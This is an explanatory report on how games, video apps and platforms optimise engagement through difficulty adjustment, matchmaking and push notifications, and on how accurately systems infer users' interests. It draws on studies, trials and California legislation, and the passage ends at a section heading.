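Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017), at the games publisher Electronic Arts, instead adjust difficulty to maximise the time a player spends progressing through a game. To do this, *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* represents the player's progress as a network of states, with a probability of moving from each state to the next.

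A simplified example shows why a medium difficulty can keep someone playing longer than an easy or a hard one. Suppose a player has ten levels left. If she wins every attempt, she finishes the game in ten attempts. If she wins half of them and has a 2% chance of giving up after each loss, she makes about 18 attempts on average. If she wins one in ten and has a 20% chance of giving up after each loss, she makes fewer than six on average.

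Xue and colleagues used the technique in several Electronic Arts games and report that engagement rose by up to 9%, with a neutral effect on revenue. The 9% is the best case, and more time in a game does not necessarily mean more enjoyment. More recently, Mi and Gao (2025) criticised traditional methods in *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* for paying too little attention to players who leave.

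In games between people, difficulty depends largely on the opponent. Most matchmaking systems pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people prefer a fair contest. In *EOMM*, another study from Electronic Arts, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) questioned that assumption. They found that churn, defined here as a player stopping for at least a week, varied with the results of the player's last three matches.

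| Last three results, most recent last | Share of players who stopped |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Their method predicts the result of every possible pairing from the players' skill, and uses these predictions to estimate each player's risk of churn. It then pairs everyone in the queue to minimise the total risk.

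Suppose four people are waiting: two strong players who have each lost twice in a row, and two weaker players who have each won twice. Fair matchmaking pairs strong with strong and weak with weak. Each match produces one winner and one loser, so the four players' risks of quitting add up to about 16.4 percentage points (2.7 + 5.1 + 3.7 + 4.9). If each strong player instead faces a weaker one and wins 90% of the time, the total falls to about 15.4. The engagement-optimised system would choose these two lopsided matches, which would probably end both winning streaks. The reduction is small, about one player in 400, but the system can repeat it at every match.

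This calculation assumes that match results cause players to quit, but players on a losing run may differ from others in ways that also make them more likely to quit. In a simulation built from real game data, Chen and colleagues found that their method kept more players than skill-based matching, but they did not test it on live players. They also mention that a company could optimise playing time "or even spending" instead of churn. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, a later theoretical paper by Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, studies how to maximise engagement over a long series of matches.

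Electronic Arts patented a matchmaking method in 2020 that can match players on factors including play style, skill, waiting time and predicted retention, according to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent No. 10,610,786*. The patent does not show that any game uses the method.

### Stories written by language models

Branching stories take a lot of work because somebody has to write every branch, including those most players never see. A language model can write branches quickly and could in principle write each one to suit the player, but it would still need a good estimate of what that player likes.

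In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can predict players' choices in such stories. Their data came from 8,167 Xbox users who volunteered to play and made 44,226 choices across six adventures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written the text and the options in advance, usually with four options at each decision point. The plot followed players' choices but did not adapt to any model of their tastes. The researchers set aside the last fifth of each player's choices and tried to predict them.

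| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 without the player's history | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 with the player's history | 34.2% |
| Always the most popular option | 36.4% |
| Collaborative filtering | 37.7% |

The history helped GPT-5, but not enough to beat a rule that ignores the individual. Even the best method improved on that rule by only 1.3 percentage points. Newer language models may do better. Yu and Riedl's software also had more information about each reader, because readers rated every stage of the story, whereas a choice shows only which of four options a person preferred.

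Preferences may not transfer well from one story to another. Collaborative filtering was right 38.9% of the time for players with some history in the same story, but 29.1% for players with history only in other stories. Xu and colleagues conclude that preferences depend heavily on context. Some of the gap may instead arise because opening choices are harder to predict. The popularity rule also did worse on them, at 30.5%, than on later choices.

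*PREFINE* (2025) adapts the text itself, although its stories are for reading, not playing. It summarises a person's tastes from their past evaluations of stories. A language model then acts as a critic with those tastes and suggests how to improve a draft without changing its premise, so the person does not have to comment on every draft. However, the critic's approval shows only that a story fits the summary, so the person still has to judge whether the story is good.

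Simulated players cost little and can run any number of trials, but they can make a method look better than it is. Yu and Riedl also tested their 2012 method on 1,000 simulated readers, and the personalised stories beat the random ones in 89% of comparisons, against 81% for new human readers. Each simulated reader had fixed tastes plus some random noise, and human tastes are probably less regular.

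Simulations that learn from real players have also had limited success. Rivera-Villicana, Zambetta and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Apprenticeship Learning for Player Modelling in Interactive Narratives*, trained software to imitate groups of people playing a text adventure. They measured overlap as the number of plot points that both the software and a given person reached, divided by the number that either reached. The average overlap ranged from 0.23 to 0.60, depending on the group.

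In *Uma metodologia para modelagem de jogadores baseada em aprendizado de máquina*, Machado (2013) trained software to identify players' preferences in the strategy game *Civilization IV*, using computer-controlled players whose preferences are written into the game's code. When he applied it to human players, some versions identified most of the preferences with over 60% accuracy. Each preference had two possible values, so random guessing would have been 50% accurate.

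## How does a system decide when to send a notification?

A feed chooses items for someone who has already opened the app, but a push notification can reach a person who is working, driving or asleep. The system therefore has to decide whether and when to send a notification, as well as what to send. A well-timed one may bring the person back within minutes, but too many may lead them to turn off the app's notifications.

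### Weighing a return visit against a lost permission

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe how Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, makes this trade-off for more than a billion users. The software tries to maximise a sum over all the remaining moments in a period, such as a day, when it could send a message:

R = Σ (r⁺ − λr⁻)

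The positive reward r⁺ is 1 when the person becomes active in the app and 0 otherwise. The negative reward r⁻ stands for harm such as the person disabling notifications. The constant λ (lambda) sets how much that harm counts against a visit.

Suppose that sending a message now, compared with sending nothing, adds 0.03 expected return visits and 0.05 expected disablements. (The disablement figure is unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple.) At λ = 0.5, sending is worth 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the software sends the message. At λ = 0.8, sending is worth 0.03 − 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.01, so the software holds it. For the same person and message, the decision changes at λ = 0.6.

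The company sets λ. The software is trained with random values of λ between 0 and 1, so Douyin's staff can change λ later without retraining. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a way to adjust business objectives. Recipients can't change λ, and their most drastic option is to withdraw permission for notifications. Because λ is no higher than 1, a withdrawal never counts for more than one return visit in this calculation, even though the company may be unable to notify that person for months. If the calculation covers only one day, λ has to account for everything that happens afterwards.

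The software adds up future rewards because one message can make the next one less effective. Suppose a message at noon has a 10% chance of bringing somebody back, and a message at 8 p.m. has a 20% chance if it is the first of the day but only 8% if it is the second. Sending both gives a 17.2% chance of a visit (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.08), while sending only the evening message gives 20%. Software that considered only the next hour would send the noon message and do worse over the day.

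### From a daily reminder to self-scheduling messages

Duolingo's 2020 system, which chooses the wording of a daily reminder, addresses a simpler version of this problem. Its engineers called it a "sleeping, recovering" bandit. "Sleeping" means that some options are unavailable at times. For example, the system can't praise a learner's streak if the learner doesn't have one. "Recovering" means that a message that has become too familiar regains its effect after going unused for a while.

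Suppose a reminder gets 12% of learners to practise when they haven't seen it recently. The day after they see it, it works on only 6%, and the rate rises by one percentage point with each further day of rest. An ordinary bandit algorithm that tried this reminder several days in a row would record rates near 6% and underestimate the message. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) describes a more general solution, in which the algorithm estimates how each option's reward depends on the time since its last use. Here it would learn to send other messages for a week and then send this one again, when its rate is back to 12%.

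LinkedIn's system collects hundreds of possible notifications for each user and reviews them at regular intervals, according to *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A ranking model picks the best one. A second model then chooses between sending it as a push notification, showing it only as a badge on the app's icon, and not sending it.

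The second model is a decision transformer, a sequence model trained on logs of past situations, decisions and results. Results are measured by predicted clicks, actual visits and a penalty for sending many notifications. Engineers specify the result they want, and the model produces the decision that usually preceded such a result in similar situations. LinkedIn sets the target at around the 70th percentile of the results the model predicts for the user. If the target were far outside the normal range, the model would have few relevant examples and might behave unpredictably.

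In a one-week test on 2% of users, this system produced 0.72% more sessions than LinkedIn's earlier policy while sending 1.68% fewer notifications. The share of notifications that people clicked did not change significantly. The gain does not come from the decision transformer alone, because the new model also used much more information about each user. The older method became unstable when the engineers gave it more information.

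Each time Douyin's system, STEPS, considers messaging a user, it also chooses when to check again. Checking every user every second would take too much computation, and checking at wide fixed intervals would miss good moments. Douyin's previous system planned each user's messages before the day began, so it could not react to what the person did that day. At each check, STEPS uses a lightweight filter to discard unpromising cases, then a model that needs more computation to examine possible content and decide whether to send a message. Some events also prompt a check, such as when a creator the user follows starts a live stream.

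To choose the waiting time, the planning model estimates the chance that the wait should be longer than each of 100 cut-offs. Suppose there were only three cut-offs, and the model estimated a 90% chance that the wait should be longer than one hour, 50% for three hours and 20% for six hours. It would multiply each chance by the distance from the previous cut-off and add up the results, which gives 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.5 hours. Most of the 100 cut-offs are at short waits, because the difference between 10 and 40 minutes matters more than that between 10 and 10.5 hours.

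In a 14-day randomised test against the previous system, STEPS raised the number of days users were active by 0.2843% and lowered the number of users who withdrew notification permission by 1.9089%. The planning model contributed roughly half or more of each gain. It spread messages out, so the share arriving within 20 minutes of the previous one fell by 36%.

### What the measures omit

Douyin measures bad experiences by counting people who revoke notification permission. This misses people who swipe away 15 messages a day and are distracted each time but never open the settings. It also misses people who would like to disable notifications but need to know when a friend writes. LinkedIn's published results contain even less about annoyance. Ocejo and colleagues say that LinkedIn's system minimises fatigue, but they report only sessions, the number of notifications and the click rate. A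 fall in the number of notifications is a reasonable sign of less fatigue, but not a measurement of it.

The measure of benefit has a similar gap, because a visit counts as a success whether or not the person was glad they came. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge part of this problem in *HGenPush*, which describes push notifications at Kuaishou, another Chinese video app. They say clicks mainly reflect initial interest, not satisfaction, and they also train the model on further feedback from users. Their system chooses content based on what a person has watched in the feed and which notifications they have clicked, and it adds age and gender when there is little behaviour to go on. Their main result is still a measure of use, a 0.181% rise in daily active users.

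Duolingo says that most people have probably swiped away one of its reminders and "felt a bit guilty". That guilt may help a learner who wants to keep practising, or it may be a small daily burden for someone who has lost interest in Spanish. A system cannot tell which is true from a record of completed lessons.

The choice of measure also affects what counts as moderate. Zhang and colleagues class anything from 1 to 20 messages a day as moderate, and part of STEPS raised the proportion of users in that range by 20.31%. It reduced the proportion who received 21 to 30 by 6.87% and the proportion who received more than 30 by 9.3%, which probably spared some people a lot of interruptions. But the proportion who received none also fell, by 4.06%, and the paper treats that as an improvement too.

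When a normally active user has not opened Douyin by the evening, STEPS becomes more likely to send a notification, because such a user is likely to respond. If a rarely active user has not opened the app by then, STEPS becomes less likely to send one. Sending more notifications to the active user makes sense if they have forgotten about the app. But if they have decided to spend the evening away from it, they get more notifications when they want fewer, and the system may record the resulting visit as a success.

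*Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (2020), a study published by Meta, says it is an open question which objective best represents long-term business value. An objective that represented the recipient's interests would be even harder to define, because those interests extend beyond the app.

### Effects on the people who receive notifications

Turning off notifications is common advice for people who want to use their phones less, but *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) observes that little research has tested it. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues ran a randomised trial with smartphone owners in India and analysed data from 237 of them. After a week of normal use, an Android app delivered each person's notifications in one of four ways for two weeks: as they arrived, in a batch every hour, in three batches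 a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all. Everyone could still open an app to look for messages. Each evening, participants rated their day on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average daily rating | As usual | Every hour | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| Found it easy to concentrate | 4.55 | 4.86 | 5.18 | 4.83 |
| Stressed | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
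| Anxious | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

Three batches a day gave the best results overall. People in this group concentrated better, felt less stressed and more productive, and unlocked their phones about a third less often than those with normal delivery. They also worried more about missing something. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear effect. People who received no notifications felt the least interrupted, but were more anxious than the group with normal delivery and did not concentrate significantly better.

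Fitz and colleagues suggest that worry about missed messages used up the attention that silencing notifications would otherwise have freed. They also note that participants could not override the app. In earlier research, people who silenced their own phones, and could turn the sound back on at any time, became more attentive. So the harm from having no notifications may come partly from having no control over them. They also cite a trial in which 30 volunteers turned off notifications for one day. The volunteers felt less distracted and more productive, but some became anxious because they could not reply as quickly as others expected.

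The batching results are encouraging but tentative. The researchers compared the groups on nearly 30 measures without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. They also excluded 108 people who had completed too few surveys, although the dropout rate was similar with and without the treatment. The trial changed the delivery of every notification, including messages from family and colleagues, so it can't show how people would feel if one video app sent fewer recommendations. That change might well cause less anxiety, since a missed video matters less than a missed message from a child's school.

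Afterwards, participants said they wanted about half as many notifications as they thought they were receiving, but they were receiving far more than they thought. People may therefore tolerate a volume they would reject if they saw the count, which is another reason not to treat a low rate of disabling notifications as approval.

### Do fewer messages mean less use?

LinkedIn's test suggests that companies can send fewer messages without losing visits. One component of its system cut notifications by 1.18% with no significant change in sessions, and the system as a whole reduced messages and increased sessions. *Is now a good time?*, by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, describes a system at Twitter that also took future consequences into account, because too many notifications can lead people to disable them. In a production experiment with this system, more users kept coming back.

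When Douyin's engineers made their filter discard more of the possible sending moments, activity hardly fell at first, but the number of active days dropped sharply once the average gap between full evaluations reached an hour. This is compatible with LinkedIn's result if notifications vary greatly in value. LinkedIn removed a small number of notifications that brought in few visits, whereas Douyin's strictest filter also discarded good opportunities to send. Neither result shows what would happen if a company halved its notifications for a year.

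Most of these tests lasted only a week or two, which is a problem because responses to notifications change over time. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that learned directly from the results in old logs. Activity jumped at first but then lost almost all of that gain, so a two-day test would have greatly overstated the version's lasting benefit.

*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports a much longer randomised trial with 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app. Aampe's software personalised the wording, timing and channel of messages for 90% of the users, and the other 10% received the app's standard messages. The researchers work for Aampe, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome.

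| | First 4 months, with marketers' help | Next 7 months, software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which users opened the app from a notification | +65.3% | +57% |
| Days with any engagement | +2.8% | +2.4% |
| Days with a conversion, such as an order | +0.3% | +0.2% |

The notifications became much better at getting clicks, but this increased app use only slightly and purchases hardly at all. In the second period, the change in conversions was smaller than its margin of error. Many of the people who tapped a notification may have been about to open the app anyway, or visits from notifications may have been a small share of all visits. All the gains shrank towards the end of the trial. Jeunen and colleagues do not report how many people turned notifications off, so it is unclear whether getting more clicks also led more people to do so.

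The platform experiments and the batching trial also support different schedules. Fitz and colleagues argue that unpredictable timing helps make notifications distracting, and their best schedule was the same every day. Douyin's system sends a message when it is most likely to be effective, and the recipient can't predict when that will be. Its longer gaps between messages should still help, but neither experiment measured the outcome the other was designed to improve.

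### Legal limits on notifications to minors

A law can ban notifications at certain hours, whatever value a company gives λ. Under California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), platforms may not notify minors from midnight to 6 a.m. without a parent's agreement, according to Fortune (2024). From September to May, the ban also covers school hours, 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays. That leaves 11 hours on a school day when a platform may send notifications without a parent's agreement. In its ruling on the law, the Northern District of California (2024) explained that the legislature had cited evidence linking minors' social media use to disrupted sleep and other problems.

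These limits are not in force. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued on free-speech grounds, and on 31 December 2024 Judge Edward Davila blocked parts of the law but let most of it stand, according to Daily Journal's *US judge partially blocks California law restricting social media notifications to minors* (2024). The notification limits were among the blocked parts, and California did not appeal against that decision, according to the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). The order is preliminary, which means the judge thought NetChoice would probably win on this point, but a final judgment could still restore the limits.

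Later news about SB 976 mostly concerns its separate restrictions on personalised feeds. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) announced that most of the law could take effect, but some parts, including the notification limits, remained blocked. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Davila refused to block the feed restrictions for Meta, TikTok and Google. By October that dispute was before the Ninth Circuit, according to *California To Court* (MediaPost, 2026).

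Until 1 January 2027, companies have to apply the law's restrictions only to users they know are minors. From that date, they must apply them to everyone they have not reasonably determined to be an adult. If a court restored the notification limits after that, a platform that had not checked its users' ages would have to stop sending notifications at night to adults too.

California has also tried a broader approach in child-safety laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 (ABC News, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). Under one of them, social media companies will be able to accept children under 16 only if they switch off "addictive" tools, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, for those children, according to the local news site DanvilleSanRamon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged Newsom to veto the bill,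 arguing that it defined addictive features so broadly that it would amount to a full ban for this age group.

The April version of the California State Assembly's *AB 1709* (2026), a bill on addictive feeds for under-16s, said that notifications could count as an addictive feature. It defined such a feature as a psychologically exploitative one that aims to maximise engagement and foreseeably leads to compulsive use. A regulator can use a log of sending times to check whether a company has obeyed a ban on notifications during certain hours, but to apply the April definition it would need evidence of what the company intended and could foresee. That evidence might include the value the company chose for λ and the tests it ran before choosing it.

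## How accurate are inferred interests?

An inferred interest can be accurate if it predicts what the person does next, if the person's history supports it, or if the person agrees with it when asked. Companies and researchers use "accuracy" for all three, although an inference can pass one test and fail another.

Suppose a man's dishwasher breaks and he watches eight repair videos in an evening. Those eight events support the label "dishwasher repair", and the label predicts well that he will watch a ninth. But if asked whether dishwasher repair interests him, he will say no. Conversely, a woman who listens to opera only on the radio would accept the label "opera", although nothing in her video history supports it.

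The television rankings and Xbox story choices described earlier tested prediction, which can succeed even when the history offers little direct support. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google video platform where a language model summarises what each user has watched and guesses at related topics that would be new to them. Once a video was on screen, users were 13.6% more likely to watch it if it came from a guess than if it came from a summary. This may be partly a selection effect, because the ranking software showed about 41% fewer videos from the guesses and may have shown only the strongest.

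### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of inferred interests that are correct. Recall is the share of a person's actual interests that the software infers. If a person has 20 interests and the software infers ten, eight of them correctly, its precision is 8/10 = 0.8 and its recall is 8/20 = 0.4.

Either figure is easy to raise at the expense of the other. Software that lists only the one interest it is surest of may reach a precision of 1, but its recall for this woman would be 0.05. If it lists every topic it knows, it will probably catch all 20 interests and bury them among thousands of wrong ones. Researchers often combine the two figures in a score called F1:

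F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.53. Researchers can measure precision by asking people to check a list of their inferred interests, but to measure recall they also have to find out which interests the list is missing.

### What Meta's users accepted and rejected

Guo and colleagues used both approaches to test Meta's readable interest profiles. First, 393 users rated 7,261 interests that the system had displayed to them, and accepted about 88.5% as accurate. Users gave these reasons for rejecting the rest:

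| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections | Share of all displayed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Had viewed the content without being interested | 41% | 4.7% |
| The interest was a passing one | 29% | 3.3% |
| No personal interest | 21% | 2.4% |
| Other | about 9% | 1.0% |

In the two largest groups, the system was usually right about what people had watched, but they did not care about the subject or had stopped caring. The dishwasher videos would belong in one of these groups.

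The 88.5% is a good result, but Meta was studying its own product, and users saw only the interests left after the software had removed those with too little evidence, applied its content policies and chosen which of the rest to display. The study also did not compare these labels with labels from a stranger's profile. People would probably accept some of those too, since many labels, such as "music", suit almost everybody.

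To measure recall, Meta had users confirm proposed interests and add any that were missing. A language model then compared the resulting lists with each system's unfiltered output. Of the first ten interests from Meta's small specialised model, about eight were correct (a precision of 0.81), but the ten missed about 70% of the interests on the user's list (a recall of 0.29).

The limit of ten explains much of the low recall. If eight correct interests are 29% of the total, a typical user had about 28 interests, so even a perfect list of ten would have had a recall of only about 0.36. Meta's previous model did much worse, with a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.13. Without the limit, the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.71, against 0.55 for the specialised model, which Meta had trained specifically to get the first ten right.

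In a separate test, Guo and colleagues measured the downside of Meta's rule of three supporting events. The last two columns of the table below convert their percentages into approximate counts for a person with 100 interests on the reference list.

| Supporting events required | Precision | Recall | Correct interests kept | Wrong interests kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% | 46 | 20 |
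| One | 74.5% | 41.5% | 42 | 14 |
| Three | 77.4% | 28.7% | 29 | 8 |

Requiring one event removes about six wrong interests and five correct ones. Requiring three removes another six wrong ones, but also about 13 more correct ones. Meta chose three because it wanted the displayed interests to be precise. That makes sense for a list people will read, since they notice a wrong label more readily than a missing one. A language model wrote the reference lists for this test, so "correct" means that an inferred interest matched the model's list, and the precision figures are not comparable with the 88.5% from users.

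The events used to support an inferred interest may be irrelevant to it. A language model rated 77.2% of the links that Meta's software had made between events and interests as relevant. If the errors were independent, all three events would be relevant for only about 46% of interests with exactly three supporting events. The software also linked only 54.4% of the events in people's histories to any interest in their profiles. Some of the remaining events were probably idle viewing, and others may have come from interests missing from the profiles.

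### Support in the history is not agreement

*GISTBench*, another study from Meta (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), tests whether language models infer interests that the history supports. The model must list the events behind each interest, and a second language model discards any off-topic events. The interest passes if the remaining events include two deliberate positive actions, such as likes or saves, three passive ones, such as long views, or one deliberate and two passive. It fails if more than three skips or two dislikes count against it. For example, "pottery" would pass with one like and two long views, but not with one like and one long view.

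The researchers tested eight now-old open-weight models on artificial histories assembled from real users' activity. DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 82% and a recall of 44%, while GPT-OSS-120B had 78% and 60%. Every model with usable results had higher precision than recall, as in Meta's own product. True recall was probably lower, because the benchmark counts only interests that at least one of the tested models found. Models failed most often by claiming an interest without enough positive events to support it.

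Fostiropoulos and colleagues also ran the models on the histories of 593 real users who had reported their interests in a survey. For a typical user, only 25% of the interest categories that Qwen3-VL-235B proposed met the evidence rule. Yet 57% of its proposals matched interests that users had reported, and it identified 66% of all reported interests, more than any other model. A strict evidence rule can therefore exclude many interests that people say they have.

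Across the eight models, benchmark scores and scores against the survey had a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean the same ordering of models. This suggests that the benchmark is a reasonable way to choose between models, but it doesn't show that a person will agree with any particular inferred interest that passes.

People do not always want more of what they have watched, even when a label describes it accurately. In a Google survey, Wang and colleagues showed each of several thousand American users three videos from their own history and a label that a language model had written for those videos. More than 80% said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, but only 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. At least 9% therefore thought the label fitted but had no strong wish for more. The gap may be wider in ordinary use, because only people who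 remembered watching the videos answered these questions, and those who had forgotten them may have cared less about the subject.

### Advertising profiles

In 2022, 133 Americans examined the interests that Google had inferred about them for advertising and listed on its Ad Settings page. The median list had 180 entries. Farke and Golla (2023), in *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, report that 65 participants called their list moderately or extremely accurate, 50 somewhat accurate, 15 slightly accurate and three not at all accurate. Each participant rated the list as a whole, so someone could call it moderately accurate even if dozens of entries were wrong.

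The results also depend on how the question is worded. Farke and Golla cite an earlier study of profiles from four companies, including Google and Facebook, in which people were strongly interested in only 27% of the listed topics. People can consider a topic accurate without being strongly interested in it. A man who watches one football match a year might accept "football" as accurate without wanting football advertisements.

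Data brokers, which gather information from many websites and sell it to advertisers, usually know less about a person than a platform does about its own users. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) compared brokers' labels with the answers of people on an Australian survey panel. The figures below are averages across brokers.

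| Broker's label | Correct | Share of the population it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Male | 42.3% | about 50% |

The fitness label adds more information than the sports label, although the sports label looks the most accurate. In Australia, 48% of people are interested in fitness, compared with 82% of those given the label. For sports, an advertiser who picked Australians at random would already be right 67% of the time. The definitions were also broad, so anyone who played, followed or attended any sport, or wanted to read about it, counted as interested in sports.

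The label "male" was correct less than half the time, possibly because the survey panel contained more women than men, which would have made any "male" label wrong more often. The same problem affects the interest labels, because their population figures came from other surveys and the panel's own rates may have been different.

Smaller studies also found poor data. For *What do they know about me?* (2015), Rao, Schaub and Sadeh interviewed eight graduate students about their profiles, surveyed another 100 people, and reported inaccuracy of up to 80%. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) described what brokers sent in reply to legal requests for personal data. Four brokers sent vague inferences, with several age ranges for one person or contradictory interests.

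Information that a company collects itself can be more useful than information it buys. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, Neumann and Tucker studied how advertisers can reach people who decide on IT purchases. Advertisers did better with a publisher's own demographic data, or with the context in which an advertisement appeared, than with purchased audience lists or random selection. The brokers' results are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a feed based on years of the same person's activity.

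### When are the inferences more accurate?

**Amount of history.** GISTBench gave GPT-OSS-120B between 50 and 200 events at a time. With more events, the model proposed fewer interests (49, down from 109) but supported them better, and its recall rose from 86% to 97%. These recall figures come from a separate run and are not comparable with the 60% above. The benchmark does not cover people with short histories, and Google's system writes profiles only for users who have watched enough videos, so we can learn little about newcomers from either.

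**Recency.** A long history can also preserve outdated interests and facts. Rao and colleagues interviewed a student who lived in Pittsburgh and Boston, but whose profile also included Oceanside, California, where the student had lived about five years earlier. Meta's system removes an inferred interest when the evidence for it weakens. This helps clear out old hobbies, but it may also remove seasonal ones, such as skiing, if the system looks back over too short a period.

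**Stable tastes and passing events.** Users of Google's Ad Settings page complained about interests inferred from a single search or from a search made on someone else's behalf. Requiring several events before inferring an interest filters out a single search, but not an intense week of wedding planning. Piao and Breslin describe research that infers interests from the accounts people follow, partly because these change less than the topics people post about. The resulting profiles are more stable but may be slow to reflect a real change in interests.

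**Broad and specific labels.** Broad labels are easier to get right. When Google's researchers gave a language model one user's video titles in viewing order, it produced the label "bengali tv shows". When they grouped similar videos first, the model named particular series. The broad label is probably correct for anyone who watches several of these series, but it would not help much in choosing the next video.

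People also tend to describe their interests in more specific terms than advertising profiles use. Before seeing their Google profiles, participants in the Ad Settings study labelled their own searches, videos and map activity with interests they thought Google would infer. Only 700 of the 2,615 labels, or 27%, appeared in their profiles. Many of the others were too specific, such as "Minecraft", while some were too general, such as "Maps". A profile can be correct at one level of detail and still miss what the person cares about at another, so this mismatch does not make Google's labels wrong.

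The brokers' "male" label was correct 51.4% of the time in households without children and 37.2% of the time in households with them. Neumann and colleagues suspect that family members used the same devices. Sharing can't fully explain the errors, because the label was barely better than chance even in households without children.

Readable profiles may leave out sensitive interests on purpose. Google's video system discards any new profile that its safety filter flags and keeps the user's previous one. In the Ad Settings study, some people labelled their activity with words such as "depression" or "Christianity", which Google did not allow as advertising interests. Accuracy ratings for displayed labels therefore don't measure how well a system infers sensitive interests, and the system may have detected an interest even if it shows no label for it.

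**People with unusual tastes.** Collaborative filtering has less evidence when few people share someone's tastes. Language models can recognise a rare interest from the text alone, but not reliably. In GISTBench, 41% of the supported interest categories were each found by only one of seven models, and unusual interests were overrepresented among them.

Accuracy also varies with social position. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) tested 15 data brokers in five field studies. According to a summary of the main result by their co-author Sapiezynski (2024), people with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. Occupation, race, gender and household arrangements often mattered too, although this varied by country. An average accuracy figure can hide such differences, especially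 when the test leaves out the people a system knows least about.

### How consistent are people themselves?

People do not always give the same answer twice, which limits how accurate any estimate of their preferences can appear. The 2017 thesis *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* cites a study in which only 60% of people gave the same rating when they rated items again, though some of the others may have changed theirs by only one point. It also cites research in which asking people to re-rate items raised a recommender's accuracy by around 5%, presumably because the second rating evened out some of the noise in the first.

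Suppose a woman thinks a film deserves four stars, but her mood affects her rating. On half of all evenings she would give it 4, on a quarter 3 and on a quarter 5. Even a system that knows her opinion perfectly can do no better in the long run than predict 4 every time, and it will be exactly right only half the time. Researchers often measure error by squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which here gives a minimum of √0.5, or about 0.71 stars.

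Researchers call this limit the magic barrier, and near it they can't reliably tell which system is better. If a second system always predicts 4.2 for the film, its long-run error is slightly larger than the ideal system's, at about 0.73. But if she gives the film 5 on the evening of the test, the second system is off by only 0.8 and the ideal one by 1. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) shows that this can happen across a whole test. When the same users rated the same films again, a theoretically ideal system could rank last of the three systems compared.

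The same reasoning applies to profile labels. If people changed their minds about one label in 20 from day to day, even a profile containing only labels they usually accept would score about 95%. Meta's 88.5% would then be about 6.5 points below the best possible score, rather than 11.5.

A history can also support more than one reasonable interpretation, even when the person is consistent. In *Standing in Your Shoes*, Lu, Ma and colleagues asked 16 people to rate 15 films each and explain every rating in a sentence. Three outsiders then studied each person's ratings and comments and estimated how much that person would like other films. Pairs of outsiders chose the same point on a five-point scale 38% of the time, and 68% when the researchers reduced the scale to two levels. Their agreement was 0.425 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The outsiders had a written reason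 for every rating, which a pause or a skip in a feed doesn't provide.

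## Does what people do show what they want?

Most recommender systems rely on the revealed-preference assumption that people choose what they want, so a record of their choices is a record of their preferences. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) object in *The Inversion Problem* that engineers build software to predict clicks in the hope that it will identify preferences. Such software can become very good at predicting clicks without getting any better at identifying what its users would ask for.

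There is still a strong case for assuming that what people do shows what they want. A typical user of the Chinese video platform in Luo and colleagues' study responds to about 400 videos a day just by watching and swiping, and nobody would answer 400 questions a day. Observing behaviour requires no extra effort from the user and reflects changes in taste as they happen. Behaviour is also less open to vanity than a survey answer, because it is easier to say you love documentaries than to spend an hour watching one. Much of the time, people do choose what they want. Someone who searches for a bread recipe, reads it to the end and saves it almost certainly wanted a bread recipe.

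The main objection to inferring what people want from what they do is that people also act on impulse. Meta's users, for example, rejected some inferred interests because they had viewed the content without caring about it.

### Two selves using one app

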